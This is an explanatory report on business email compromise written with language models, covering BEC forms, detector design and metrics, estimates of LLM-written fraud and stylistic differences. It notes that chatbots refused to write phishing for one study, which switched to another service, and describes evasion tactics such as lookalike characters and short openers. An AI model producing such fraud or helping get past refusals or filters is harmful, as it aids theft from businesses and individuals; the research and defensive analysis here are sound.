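# Business email compromise written by language models, and whether older fraud detectors still recognise it

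## Business email compromise and how text detectors work

Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud by email in which the sender poses as a trusted business contact, or takes over that contact's account, to obtain money or data. It is a form of phishing, which uses deceptive messages to make people click, log in, disclose something or pay. A typical phishing email carries a harmful attachment or a link to a false login page, but a BEC email often has neither. It asks an employee to do a routine task, such as paying a bill or updating a bank account number, through the company's normal channels. When there is no link or attachment, an email filter has little to examine besides the sender's technical details and the text.

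Large language models (LLMs), which write or rewrite text on instruction, can change those words with little effort. Many fraud detectors were trained on messages written by people, some of them more than twenty years ago, and it isn't obvious that they still recognise fraud written by a model.

### The main forms

In executive impersonation, the fraudster poses as the chief executive or another senior manager and tells someone in finance to make a payment. In supplier invoice fraud, the fraudster poses as a vendor and sends a false invoice, or a notice that the vendor's bank details have changed, so that the victim pays into the wrong account. In payroll diversion, the fraudster poses as an employee and asks the payroll office to send the next salary to a different account. In gift card fraud, the fraudster poses as a manager and asks a subordinate to buy cards and email back the codes.

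The forms overlap in practice. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million emails sent between 3 and 5 August 2026. Each email impersonated an executive of the recipient's company and told its accounts payable department to pay nearly $50,000 by ACH, the US system for bank-to-bank transfers. A fake invoice from ServiceNow, a business software company, appeared below the signature, followed by an invented exchange in which executives of the two firms discussed the purchase. Microsoft found signs of generative AI in the template's code but could not tell from them how much of the content a model had produced.

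Some BEC targets data as well as money. On 1 June 2026, a single operation reached more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations in under three hours, according to Microsoft's review of that quarter. In the first batch of emails, the senders posed as sales executives and asked for the accounts receivable ageing report, which lists the customers who owe a company money. A fraudster can use that list to choose whom to send a false invoice. In the second batch, the senders posed as the chief executive or president and asked to change the account for salary payments. Neither batch contained a malicious link or attachment.

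### Spoofed senders and compromised accounts

Spoofing means imitating the contact from outside. The crudest version changes only the display name, while a more elaborate one uses a lookalike domain. The *Cyber Brief for CFOs* (2026) from Eftsure, which sells payment security, describes a fraud against a town that used a domain name with a capital "I" in place of a lowercase "l". The fraudster switched a scheduled payment from cheque to electronic transfer, and the theft went unnoticed for 45 days.

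A spoofer can also claim to send from the real domain. Mail systems check for this with SPF, which lists the servers that may send mail for a domain, DKIM, which adds a cryptographic signature, and DMARC, which ties both to the address the reader sees. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* for July to September 2026 counted about 129 million malicious messages that spoofed the true domains of business services such as DocuSign, though that figure covers phishing in general, not BEC alone. Many of these messages reached their recipients despite failing the checks, because an organisation or a user had set up an exception.

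The June operation used a properly configured Slovak domain, so its emails passed SPF and DKIM. Passing these checks showed that the emails came from that domain, but the domain had no connection to the executives whose names they carried.

With a compromised account, the fraudster writes from the contact's own mailbox and can often draw on real correspondence. Multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, does not always prevent this. In an adversary-in-the-middle attack, the criminal sits between the victim and the real login service and intercepts the sign-in as it happens, which defeats the weaker kinds of second factor (Microsoft, 2026, describing an April campaign). The Hacker News' *Microsoft 365 AitM Phishing Hijacks Accounts to Collect Payroll and Finance Emails* (2026) reports a finding by Arctic Wolf Labs security researchers that criminals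 used accounts hijacked in this way to identify people who handle money and collect their email. A message from such an account has the right address and passes every sender check, so detection has to rely more on the wording and the request itself.

### Losses and opening messages

Victims reported losing $3,046,598,558 to BEC in 2025, across 24,768 complaints, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles reports to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Only investment fraud cost more, at $8.6 billion. BEC losses were about 3% higher than in 2023, while losses from all reported internet crime grew by two thirds over the same period.

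BEC stands out for the size of each loss, which averages roughly $123,000 per complaint, compared with about $1,100 for complaints that the FBI files under phishing and spoofing. Private individuals lose such sums too. In August 2025, people closing on a home wired more than $449,000 after receiving an email that impersonated their attorneys. The FBI's recovery team got the receiving account frozen with the full amount still in it. These figures include only fraud that somebody noticed and reported, so they leave out an unknown share.

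Few of these frauds open with an explicit request. In Microsoft's data for April to June 2026, generic outreach such as "Are you at your desk?" made up 87–92% of first BEC messages each month, while explicit requests for a transaction or document made up 3–8%. Over the whole quarter, payroll changes, gift cards and invoices each accounted for about 2% of first messages, and vague requests for help with a task accounted for another 4%. Microsoft says fraudsters hold back the request because they prefer to start a conversation first.

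These are shares of messages, not of victims or money, and one campaign can change them. Microsoft detected nearly 9 million BEC messages in April and 3.4 million in May, and attributed the April surge to a small number of large campaigns. Invoice requests had fallen to under 0.4% of the total by June, but the August campaign then sent about a million emails asking for payment straight away, which would equal more than a quarter of a normal month's volume.

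Still, the generic openers limit how accurate a detector can be if it reads only the text of one message at a time. A five-word question about someone's whereabouts is fraudulent because of who sent it and what comes next, and a real manager could send the same words. This limit applies whether a person or a language model wrote the message.

### How a text detector is made

A text detector is a program that learns from examples. Adjei and Ayivor (2025) built several specifically for BEC, and their paper, *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency*, is a convenient example to follow.

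To build their detectors, Adjei and Ayivor started with 7,990 emails already labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. The 4,003 legitimate emails came from the archive of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. GPT-4 generated the 3,987 fraudulent ones, which covered 30 types of BEC. Adjei and Ayivor trained their detectors on four fifths of the collection and held back 1,586 messages for testing. A detector can memorise its training examples, so only new messages can show whether it learned anything more general.

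Next, the detector converts the text into numbers called features. The oldest method counts words, usually giving more weight to words that are frequent in one message but rare in the collection. Style features measure how the message is written. Adjei and Ayivor computed 35 of these, including appeals to authority, hedging words, positive sentiment, the proportion of capital letters and the number of links. One feature they invented, the "Smiling Assassin Score", combines politeness with urgency, but removing it made almost no difference. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. "Transfer the funds" and "send the money" share only the word "the", but their embeddings should be similar.

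A classifier then turns the features into a score. One of the simplest, logistic regression, gives each feature $x_i$ a weight $w_i$ and computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)}}$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability of fraud and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts the weights until $p$ comes out high for the messages labelled as fraud and low for the others. Adjei and Ayivor applied this method to word counts. For the style features they used CatBoost, which combines hundreds of small decision trees, and they also trained DistilBERT, a compact neural language model that works from the text directly.

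The last step is a threshold, the score above which the system acts. Adjei and Ayivor used two thresholds. The system delivers email that scores below the lower one, blocks email that scores above the higher one and sends the rest to a human reviewer. They set the thresholds by estimating the cost of each mistake, about $25 for investigating a legitimate email and $129,192 for missing a fraud. At these costs, the best policy lets almost nothing through unreviewed, which no company could staff, and they acknowledge that the calculation leaves out analysts' workload. The $129,192 estimate also looks much too high. It is the average loss per complaint to the FBI in 2024, and people mostly complain after they have lost money, while the typical BEC email that gets past a filter presumably earns its sender nothing.

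Adjei and Ayivor's CatBoost detector, set to a low threshold, missed one fraud in the test, a five-word message too short for the style features to measure much. As a safeguard, they proposed sending a message to a reviewer if it has fewer than 15 words and contains a financial term such as "payment" or "invoice". But their listed terms would not have matched the missed message, which used "Pmnt" instead of "payment". The rule would also miss "Are you at your desk?", which contains no financial term.

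### Fraud detection and authorship detection

A fraud detector classifies messages as fraudulent or legitimate, while an authorship detector classifies text as written by an LLM or a person. People easily confuse the two because both take in an email and output a probability. But an honest accounts clerk may ask a chatbot to tidy up a payment reminder, and many criminals write their own emails. A company that blocked all machine-written mail would therefore block the clerk's reminder and still let in fraud written by people.

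The training data can also introduce this confusion unintentionally. In Adjei and Ayivor's collection, GPT-4 wrote every fraudulent email, and Enron staff wrote every legitimate one in 2001 or 2002. A program that had learned only to tell GPT-4's writing from theirs would get a near-perfect score on this test without being able to recognise fraud.

Logistic regression on plain word counts reached an AUC of 1.0000, where 1 means that every fraud in the test scored higher than every legitimate message. DistilBERT, a far more elaborate system, got the same score. Counting words is unlikely to be enough to detect a fraud that costs businesses $3 billion a year, so the test was probably easy. The detectors may have used a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with fraud. Machine authorship is an obvious candidate. Adjei and Ayivor concede that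 business English has changed since Enron and that GPT-4's frauds may lack the tricks of practised criminals.

### Distribution shift and transfer

Distribution shift is a difference between the messages a detector was trained on and those it is later used on. Transfer is how well the detector performs on the new messages without retraining. A held-back test set like the one above does not measure transfer, because it comes from the same pool as the training data and shares its peculiarities.

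The shift can come from changes in fraudulent or legitimate mail. If criminals start using LLMs, a detector that relied on clumsy grammar or stock phrases will miss more fraud. The detector may also raise more false alarms if ordinary employees start writing with LLMs, even when the fraud itself hasn't changed. Both changes could happen at once.

How much a shift harms a detector depends on the features it uses. Adjei and Ayivor altered some of their fraudulent emails with characters from other alphabets that look like ordinary letters, and normally converted these back before analysis. When they switched the conversion off, the share of altered frauds that CatBoost caught fell from 93% to 51%, while the word-count detector's share stayed near 99%. Word counts may be more robust, but it is equally possible that the detector recognised GPT-4's vocabulary despite the altered spelling, in which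 case the robustness would not carry over to emails GPT-4 didn't write.

### Measuring a detector

Every decision a detector makes falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a fraud it flags and a false negative (FN) a fraud it misses; a false positive (FP) is a legitimate message it flags and a true negative (TN) one it leaves alone. Three common measures follow from these counts:

- Recall, the share of frauds that the detector catches, is TP / (TP + FN).
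- The false-positive rate, the share of legitimate messages that it wrongly flags, is FP / (FP + TN).
- Precision, the share of flagged messages that are in fact fraudulent, is TP / (TP + FP).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines all four counts in one number:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

It runs from −1, when every decision is wrong, to 1, when every decision is right, and 0 is no better than chance.

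Precision and MCC depend on how common fraud is, so test results are easy to misread. If 100 of a million emails are fraudulent, a detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate will catch 90 of them, but it will also flag about 1,000 of the 999,900 legitimate emails. Only 90 of its roughly 1,090 alerts will be real, a precision of about 8%.

About half the messages in Adjei and Ayivor's test set were frauds, a far higher share than in a real inbox. At the low threshold, CatBoost caught 784 of 785 frauds and wrongly flagged 37 of 801 legitimate emails, a false-positive rate of 4.6%. Its precision was 95% and its MCC was 0.95. At the same rates, the detector would raise about 46,000 false alarms to catch the 100 frauds in the million emails.

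| Detector, on a million emails with 100 frauds | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | False alarms | Precision | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 0.1% false-positive rate | 90 | 10 | about 1,000 | 8.3% | 0.27 |
| 60% recall, 0.1% false-positive rate | 60 | 40 | about 1,000 | 5.7% | 0.18 |
| CatBoost at the rates in Adjei and Ayivor's test | about 100 | about 0 | about 46,000 | 0.2% | 0.05 |

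The middle row shows what might happen if criminals change the wording of their emails while legitimate mail stays the same. Recall drops from 90% to 60%, so four times as many frauds get through. Precision falls by less than three percentage points, and overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, stays at 99.9%. The security team's queue shrinks from about 1,090 alerts to 1,060, which would look like normal daily variation. The 30 extra missed frauds don't appear in the queue, and the company may learn of them only when a supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

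## How much of this fraud is written with language models

The best available estimate is that LLMs wrote at least 14% of BEC emails in April 2025. The true share may have been much higher, and it has probably risen since. Other published figures range between 0.5% of BEC complaints to the FBI and 82.6% of phishing emails, but they measure different things.

### Three years of malicious email

In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (2025), Hao, Tran and colleagues analysed hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda, an email security company, detected between February 2022 and April 2025. The team came from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda.

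Nobody can check the answers in such a study, because criminals don't disclose how they wrote an email and readers can't reliably tell. Hao and colleagues got around this by using malicious emails sent before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, which people almost certainly wrote themselves. If an authorship detector attributes one of these emails to an LLM, it is almost certainly wrong, so the share it flags is its false-positive rate.

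The assumption isn't perfect, because developers could already buy access to GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, in 2022. But if criminals used it, the detector's measured false-positive rate would be only slightly too high, and later estimates of LLM use slightly too low.

The team couldn't use the older emails to measure how many LLM-written emails a detector misses, so it generated a varied set with LLMs and tested the detectors on those as well.

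The researchers ran three authorship detectors over the whole collection, and all three showed a steady rise in LLM use after ChatGPT's release. By April 2025, the most precise detector was flagging about 51% of spam and 14% of BEC as LLM-written, figures the researchers present as minimums.

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) links the gap to how BEC works. A BEC email typically asks one senior person for one payment, while spam goes out in bulk, so a spammer has more use for a tool that can reword the same message many times. Two of the spam emails Barracuda reproduces look like rewordings of each other. This explanation is plausible, but part of the gap could also arise because detectors miss more LLM-written BEC than LLM-written spam.

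### From flagged emails to generated emails

An authorship detector misses some LLM-written emails and wrongly flags some human-written ones, so the share it flags can differ from the share that LLMs wrote. Anyone who knows both error rates can correct for them.

Let $p$ be the true share of generated emails and $q$ the share that the detector flags. FPR is the false-positive rate, and TPR (the true-positive rate) is the detector's recall on generated emails. The flagged emails consist of the generated ones it catches and the human-written ones it wrongly flags:

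$$q = p \times \text{TPR} + (1 - p) \times \text{FPR}$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

In an invented example, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate and 80% recall flags 200 of 1,000 emails, so $q$ is 20%. The true share of generated emails is then (0.20 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 24%. With 240 generated emails and 760 human-written ones, the detector would flag 192 correctly and about 8 wrongly, which matches the total of 200.

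The next table, also invented, shows what happens if the false-positive rate is different. Recall stays at 80% throughout.

| False-positive rate | True share if the detector flags 20% | True share if the detector flags 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.0% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 24.1% | 2.5% |
| 3% | 22.1% | 0% |
| 5% | 20.0% | impossible (below zero) |
| 10% | 14.3% | impossible (below zero) |

Each extra percentage point of false positives lowers the estimate by roughly one point. An error of a point or two hardly matters when the detector flags a fifth of all emails, but when it flags only 3%, the same error can determine whether the estimate shows any LLM use at all. Estimates for the period just after ChatGPT's release are therefore the least reliable.

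The formula also shows that the flagged share is lower than the true share whenever the number of generated emails the detector misses exceeds the number of human-written emails it wrongly flags. If a detector with 80% recall flags 14% of emails, the true share is above 14% as long as the false-positive rate is below about 3.3%. Barracuda's summary of the study gives neither error rate, but a detector chosen for its precision probably meets that condition.

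For BEC, recall is the bigger worry. If the detector caught only 30% of generated BEC emails, again with a 1% false-positive rate, a flagged share of 14% would mean a true share of about 45%, not far from the figure for spam. The 30% is invented, but there is good reason to think recall is lower for BEC, because many of these emails are very short.

### What the estimate can miss

Tools that detect AI-written text often need at least 250 characters to work at all, and most become more accurate with longer samples, according to BetaNews' *Most AI detectors can't tell if a phishing email was written by a bot*. The article cites Egress, an email security company, which found that 44.9% of phishing emails were under 250 characters and another 26.5% were under 500. The tools would therefore be unreliable or useless on 71.4% of phishing emails.

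These figures cover phishing in general. BEC is probably even harder to assess, because many first messages are short, generic openers such as "Are you at your desk?" (21 characters).

If a study excludes short emails, its result covers only the long ones, but if it includes them, the detector will probably count most of them as human-written whoever wrote them. Suppose a detector could judge only 28.6% of BEC emails, which is Egress's proportion for phishing, and LLMs wrote 14% of those. LLMs would then have written at least 4% of all BEC emails, but 71.4% would remain undecided, so the true share could be anywhere from 4% to 75%. The top of that range isn't realistic, because a criminal who needs only five words gains little from an LLM. An LLM would be more useful later, once the victim has replied and needs persuading.

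The sample is biased because it contains only emails that Barracuda detected. Barracuda suggests that generated emails probably get past filters more easily because their writing is more formal and correct. If so, LLMs wrote a larger share of the emails that Barracuda missed than of those it caught. Most of the recipients were also in countries where English is widely spoken. The share could be quite different for fraud in languages such as Japanese or Finnish, which fewer foreign criminals could have written convincingly without help.

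Both error rates could also have changed. The team measured false positives on the way people wrote in 2022, and people may write differently now, perhaps because they have picked up habits from chatbots. They measured recall on emails they had generated themselves, but criminals may use other models, or use the same ones differently. Hao and colleagues found evidence that attackers use LLMs to polish their emails. If a criminal writes a draft and asks an LLM only to fix the grammar, the result may keep so few traces of the model that a detector could easily miss it. Most of these problems would make the 14% estimate too low, though a change in human writing could make it too high.

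The estimate is also getting old. In February 2026, MIT Technology Review was still citing the study's April 2025 result for spam, as Barracuda (2026) noted on its site. If the share of this fraud written with LLMs rose steadily from zero in November 2022 to 14% in April 2025 and kept rising at the same rate, it would reach about 24% in December 2026. This projection is crude, and the real share may well be growing faster, because LLMs have become much cheaper and better since April 2025.

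### Why vendor figures are higher

KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, reported signs of AI use in 82.6% of phishing emails, about six times the BEC figure from Hao and colleagues. Part of the difference is that KnowBe4 counted all kinds of phishing. Most phishing is sent in bulk, so its share of LLM writing should be closer to that of spam.

False positives might explain the remaining gap between 51% and 82.6%. If LLMs wrote 51% of phishing emails and KnowBe4's method caught 95% of those, it would also have to flag about 70% of the human-written emails to reach 82.6%. A usable authorship detector shouldn't have such a high false positive rate, but a checklist of suspicious features easily could. If a checklist has twelve features and each appears independently in 10% of human-written emails, 72% of human-written emails will have at least one.

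Some of the features that security companies list as signs of AI are very common. In *How ChatGPT Upended Email*, Mimecast, which sells email security, gives examples of malicious emails it considers AI-generated and lists the "indicators" for each. For one BEC email, the indicators are the phrase "I hope this message finds you well" and the repetition of "gift cards" and "surprise". For another, the only indicator is "Hello!". Plenty of people began emails with these greetings before 2022. KnowBe4 may not have counted this way, but a percentage of emails with signs of AI means little until somebody has looked for the same signs in email from before ChatGPT.

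Alternatively, KnowBe4's figure may be accurate but measure something broader. A criminal can use AI to translate a message, write the code that lays it out or draw a logo, and still write the English text by hand. All of these count as AI use, but a test of who wrote the words would not necessarily detect them. People who repeat the number tend to drop this distinction. For example, *SoK* (2025), an academic survey of LLM-generated phishing, gives it as 82% of phishing emails using LLMs.

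The results from Hao and colleagues have also been reported imprecisely. Barracuda says that AI generated 14% of BEC attacks, while Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, says that 14% "showed signs of AI use", which sounds weaker but refers to the same finding. Greenberg, in *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated*, applies the 51% to "all malicious and spam emails". Anyone who took that literally would overestimate the share for BEC by a factor of more than three.

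### What victims report

At the other extreme, the FBI tagged only 135 of its 24,768 BEC complaints in 2025 as AI-related, or 0.5%. Those complaints accounted for $30.3 million in losses, about 1% of the BEC total. The bureau's tables for 2023 and 2024 don't include this category, so the figures can't be compared with those years.

The tag depends on what victims know and choose to mention, and most can't tell whether an LLM wrote the email that deceived them. If the 14% share also applied to complaints, LLMs would have written the emails in about 3,500 cases, roughly 26 times the 135 that were tagged. This comparison is rough, because generated emails may succeed more or less often than human-written ones, and because the tag also covers cloned voices. A complaint from a finance clerk deceived by a chief executive's cloned voice would count among the 135 even if a person had written every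 email.

Comparing types of crime suggests that the tag mostly measures how visible the AI was. Victims mentioned AI in 6% of investment fraud complaints but in only 0.4% of complaints about phishing and spoofing, even though Hao and colleagues found LLMs most often in bulk email. The FBI says that investment fraudsters use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities and chief executives. Victims may well recognise these as fake afterwards, whereas a well-written email has no comparable signs of AI for them to notice.

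The average reported loss was about $224,000 in AI-related BEC complaints, compared with $123,000 for BEC as a whole. This difference doesn't show that AI makes the fraud more lucrative. With only 135 AI-related complaints, a few large losses could account for it. Companies that lose a lot also probably investigate more thoroughly and are more likely to discover that AI was involved.

Investment complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million of the more than $8 billion in investment losses, and the FBI says this gap demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap doesn't demonstrate it, because it would be the same if criminals hadn't used AI in the other cases.

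### Two campaigns from 2026

It is hard to establish whether a campaign used an LLM, even with the emails in hand. The operation of 1 June 2026, which asked for ageing reports and payroll changes, reached more than 67,000 people with personalised messages in 164 minutes, or over 400 a minute. Microsoft attributes this to ordinary automation, although the speed and personalisation could be mistaken for signs of AI. A script assembled the emails with a standard Python library, filling in each recipient's address, the name of the impersonated executive and a tracking code, and sent them through Amazon's bulk email service.

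The script also saved the criminals from researching individual victims. It sent emails to shared mailboxes with names like "payroll" and "accountsreceivable", which many companies have. Each email contained an invisible one-pixel image that showed the sender who had opened it and was therefore worth pursuing. Companies have sent newsletters in much the same way for decades. An LLM may have written the two basic messages, but that would have saved only a few minutes of typing. The scale came from the script, so neither volume nor personalisation is evidence of an LLM.

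The evidence for AI is stronger in the August campaign with the fake ServiceNow invoice. Microsoft found that the email's layout code had long explanatory comments, neatly labelled sections and a very uniform structure, which are typical of code written by LLMs. Microsoft also cited em dashes and banners of equals signs.

None of this is conclusive, as Microsoft acknowledges. Professional designers also comment and label their email templates, and programmers drew banners with equals signs long before LLMs existed. The June emails also contained rows of equals signs, which Microsoft traced to the Python library that inserts them automatically between the parts of a message. Microsoft's article nevertheless opens by saying that AI has enabled criminals to improve their templates and tailor their emails. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) also begins with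 criminals' increasing use of AI and gives Microsoft's caveat near the end.

The emails also contained mistakes that a careful reader could have caught. The supposedly forwarded messages lacked the header details of real ones and were aligned with the left margin, although email programs normally indent forwarded text or set it apart. In the invented conversation between executives, the chief executive asked for the invoice to go directly to accounts payable, with "no need to copy me", but the email that reached accounts payable came from the chief executive, with the invoice below the signature. The invoice number stayed largely the same across companies, which suggests that the criminals filled in a single template, much as in June.

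One subject line contained the misspelling "ACH Parment". LLMs rarely make that kind of mistake, so a person may have typed the subject by hand or misspelled the word deliberately to get past a filter. AI quite possibly wrote the code and a person the subject line, and either could have written the rest.

How a researcher classified this one campaign could change the prevalence figure for a whole month. Microsoft counted 3.9 million BEC emails in June. Suppose LLMs wrote 14% of the emails in a month of that size. Adding a campaign of a million emails would raise the share to 32% if the researcher counted it as generated, or lower it to 11% if the researcher decided that a person wrote the text and AI wrote only the code.

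## How generated fraud differs in wording from human-written fraud

Fraud written with an LLM tends to contain fewer mistakes and sound more formal than fraud people write unaided, but it asks for the same things. Researchers have reported many other differences, such as more verbs and more personal details, but most of these depend on the prompt and the comparison text. Nearly all the figures come from phishing in general, not BEC, and many come from emails that researchers generated in a laboratory.

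### Three uses of a language model

A criminal can use an LLM to write a message from scratch, reword an existing one, or tailor one to a particular person.

A model that writes an email from scratch generates its structure, its vocabulary and usually much of the pretext (the false story that explains the request), so patterns typical of the model's writing can appear anywhere in the text.

Rewording changes a message's language but keeps its story and request. In *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation*, Dube (2025) had GPT-4 rewrite 369 emails that one Enron employee had sent. The new versions made the same points but were longer on average and more formal. Some of the formality came from Dube's instruction to use the tone of a newspaper. The originals were also ordinary work emails, not fraud.

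Tailoring adds details about the recipient, such as a supplier's name or a recent business trip. It changes the content of the message and is largely independent of style, since even a clumsy email can mention the right supplier. The details don't have to be true. Chen and colleagues point out in *SoK* that an LLM with no information about the target can still produce a plausible context, though it remains unclear whether invented details work as well as real ones.

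Hao and colleagues found signs of rewording in real malicious mail. Barracuda thinks criminals reword messages partly to test which versions get past filters and attract the most clicks, much as marketers test advertisements. If so, the wording of fraud will keep shifting towards whatever works, and any description of its style will soon be out of date.

### Errors, formality and urgency

The same study is the best source on the wording of real generated attacks. According to Barracuda, the emails attributed to an LLM were more formal than the others, with fewer grammatical errors and more sophisticated language.

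Part of this result may be circular, because an authorship detector sorted the emails into the two groups. If the detector treats formal, error-free prose as a sign of an LLM, the LLM group will be more formal and have fewer errors regardless of how criminals write. The direction of the difference is surely right, since LLMs reliably correct grammar, but its size is uncertain.

The two groups of emails did not differ significantly in urgency. This result is more informative because an authorship detector has no obvious reason to sort emails by urgency. Barracuda concludes that criminals mainly use LLMs to refine their emails, and possibly their English, without changing their tactics. If so, fraud detectors can still use pressure on the recipient as a cue, even when the grammar is perfect.

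An email can be written in correct English and still sound unnatural. Sublime Security, an email security company, describes real payroll diversion emails that imitated corporate messages but were "overly verbose and unnatural". The company judged that an LLM had probably written them, though this is again an opinion rather than a measurement. Mimecast lists further phrases from malicious emails it considers generated, including "delves into the intricacies of" and the closing line "Thank you for your time". The first would look odd in a payment request, but many legitimate emails also end with the second.

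### Grammar and vocabulary

*Analysis and prevention of AI-based phishing email attacks* (Eze and Shamir, 2024) made one of the first detailed comparisons of grammar. Eze and Shamir generated 865 phishing emails with DeepAI, a commercial service, because ChatGPT and other chatbots refused to write them. They compared these with three older collections: "Nigerian" letters, which offer a share of a fortune in return for money or bank details; the Enron archive; and Ling-Spam, a mixture of ordinary email and spam.

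| Measure | Generated phishing | Nigerian letters | Enron | Ling-Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 10.7% | 4.4% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| Pronouns | 10.1% | 7.7% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Numerals | 0.4% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 4.5% |
| Past-tense verbs | 0.05% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Average word length (characters) | 5.7 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Average sentence length (words) | 8.8 | 16.6 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
| Vocabulary diversity (0 to 1) | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

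*SoK* repeats the findings on verbs, pronouns and numerals as traits of generated phishing, and suggests that they reflect a greater emphasis on action and personal engagement. The subject matter may explain them just as well. Eze and Shamir read 100 of their generated emails, and 84 either asked the recipient to update or verify an account or warned of suspicious activity in one. Such a notice tells "you" to do something now. A Nigerian letter typically tells a long story about a dead relative and several million dollars, which takes past-tense verbs and numerals. Separating the effect of the LLM from that of the topic would require human-written account notices, and none of the three older collections has a matching set.

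The result for numerals is especially unlikely to carry over to BEC, because a fake invoice needs an amount, a date and an account number whether a person or a language model writes it.

The reported sentence lengths are also misleading. Eze and Shamir report an average of 8.8 words per sentence for their generated emails, but every full sentence in the four emails they print has at least ten words. The software probably counted greetings and sign-offs as sentences, which would make the low average largely a result of the emails' layout. One of the four, a fake library notice, has five sentences averaging 13 words. If the greeting and the two lines of the sign-off count as three more sentences, the average falls to about 9.

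Vocabulary diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, with forms such as "pay" and "paid" counted as one word. It falls as a text gets longer, because common words such as "the" and "you" recur. The generated emails averaged only 545 characters, or roughly 80 words, while Nigerian letters are often much longer. Eze and Shamir suggest that an LLM has a larger vocabulary than a person and can produce long words without the effort of typing them. A simpler explanation for the long words is that account notices often use words such as "verification" and "security".

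On most of these measures, the generated emails resemble Enron's office mail less than the Nigerian letters do. However, *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that generated phishing shared more vocabulary with legitimate email than older phishing did, based on weighted word counts. *SoK* also reviews a study in which an LLM reworded existing phishing, bringing it closer to business writing in its parts of speech, sentence lengths and variety of words.

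These findings are compatible. Eze and Shamir had a model write messages from scratch, and it mostly produced customer service notices, which don't sound like one colleague writing to another. Rewording a clumsy message can bring it closer to office English. BEC imitates office mail, so the studies of rewording are probably the better guide to it.

There is less evidence on other features. *SoK* cites a finding that generated phishing contains less punctuation. This can be true even if LLMs use more dashes, as is popularly believed, because a text can have more dashes but less punctuation overall. A Teesside University summary of its researchers' work mentions imperative verbs, complex sentences and the overuse of "we" or "you" as useful signs, but these also appear in genuine emails from managers and accounts departments.

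### Tailored messages and personal details

Tailoring emails to their recipients produces much larger differences. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) collected posts from 200 public Instagram profiles and had five LLMs use them to write spear phishing emails. The LLMs were two that anyone can download (Llama 3.3 and Gemma 7B) and three commercial ones (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4). All five are now about two years old or older. The models wrote 17,916 emails, and the researchers sent none of them to the profile owners.

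For comparison, the team took 6,000 real phishing emails from reports to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition, and kept the 3,937 that LLM judges classified as spear phishing. A panel of three LLMs then checked each real and generated email for certain traits. The team later applied the same method to legitimate emails from Enron.

| Share of emails with the trait | Generated, range across five models | Reported spear phishing | Enron |
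|---|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | 75–92% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Natural language | about 100% | 51.0% | 99% |
| Credible sender | 57–88% | 15.4% | 65% |
| Persuasiveness | 78–100% | 32.7% | 55% |
| Emotional manipulation | 74–99% | 54.4% | 7% |
| Specific request | 79–94% | 64.4% | 56% |

The large gap in personalisation was measured between emails that researchers built around personal details and whatever emails criminals happened to send. The comparison shows what an LLM can do with a person's posts, but it doesn't measure how criminals' emails have changed. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to the social media material, not to fluency alone.

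It is also puzzling that the judges found personalisation in only 8.6% of these 3,937 emails, because the team defined spear phishing as targeted, personalised and manipulative, and so selected the emails partly for being personalised. The judges may have applied a looser standard when selecting the emails than when scoring them. People may also have removed their own names before reporting the emails. Two human annotators agreed with nearly 98% of the panel's decisions about traits in a sample of 150 emails, but all 150 were generated.

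The Enron column, which the team uses to check its legitimate examples, also provides a baseline for the other columns. Enron's staff wrote natural English 99% of the time without any help, so the 51% for reported phishing reflects the people who send phishing rather than human writing in general. The generated emails are much closer to office mail than the reported attacks are in language and the credibility of the sender, but they are more personalised and emotionally manipulative than office mail. Colleagues rarely mention each other's hobbies when they want something, so a sudden reference to last month's jazz festival might itself look suspicious.

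These emails are probably emotionally manipulative because the team asked for attacks that are bound to be emotional, such as fake romantic interest, false security alarms and appeals to grief. That would explain why they are so much more manipulative than reported phishing, while Hao and colleagues found no significant difference in urgency among emails that criminals actually sent. A supplier's polite notice of new bank details would not need emotional manipulation.

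Most of the detail in the generated emails was invented. Each email named between 17 and 50 people, places, organisations and similar items, but only one or two came from the target's profile. In BEC, the equivalent details would be suppliers, invoice numbers and colleagues' names. The recipient can often check those, so inventing them is riskier for a fraudster than inventing a music festival.

### Persuasion in fraud and in legitimate mail

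Chen and colleagues measured persuasion in both legitimate and fraudulent text, using six well-known principles: authority, liking (friendliness, compliments and common ground), reciprocity (returning a favour), social proof (pointing to what others do), scarcity and commitment. A language model that other researchers had trained to recognise persuasion scored each message on 21 pairs of principles, including each principle paired with itself.

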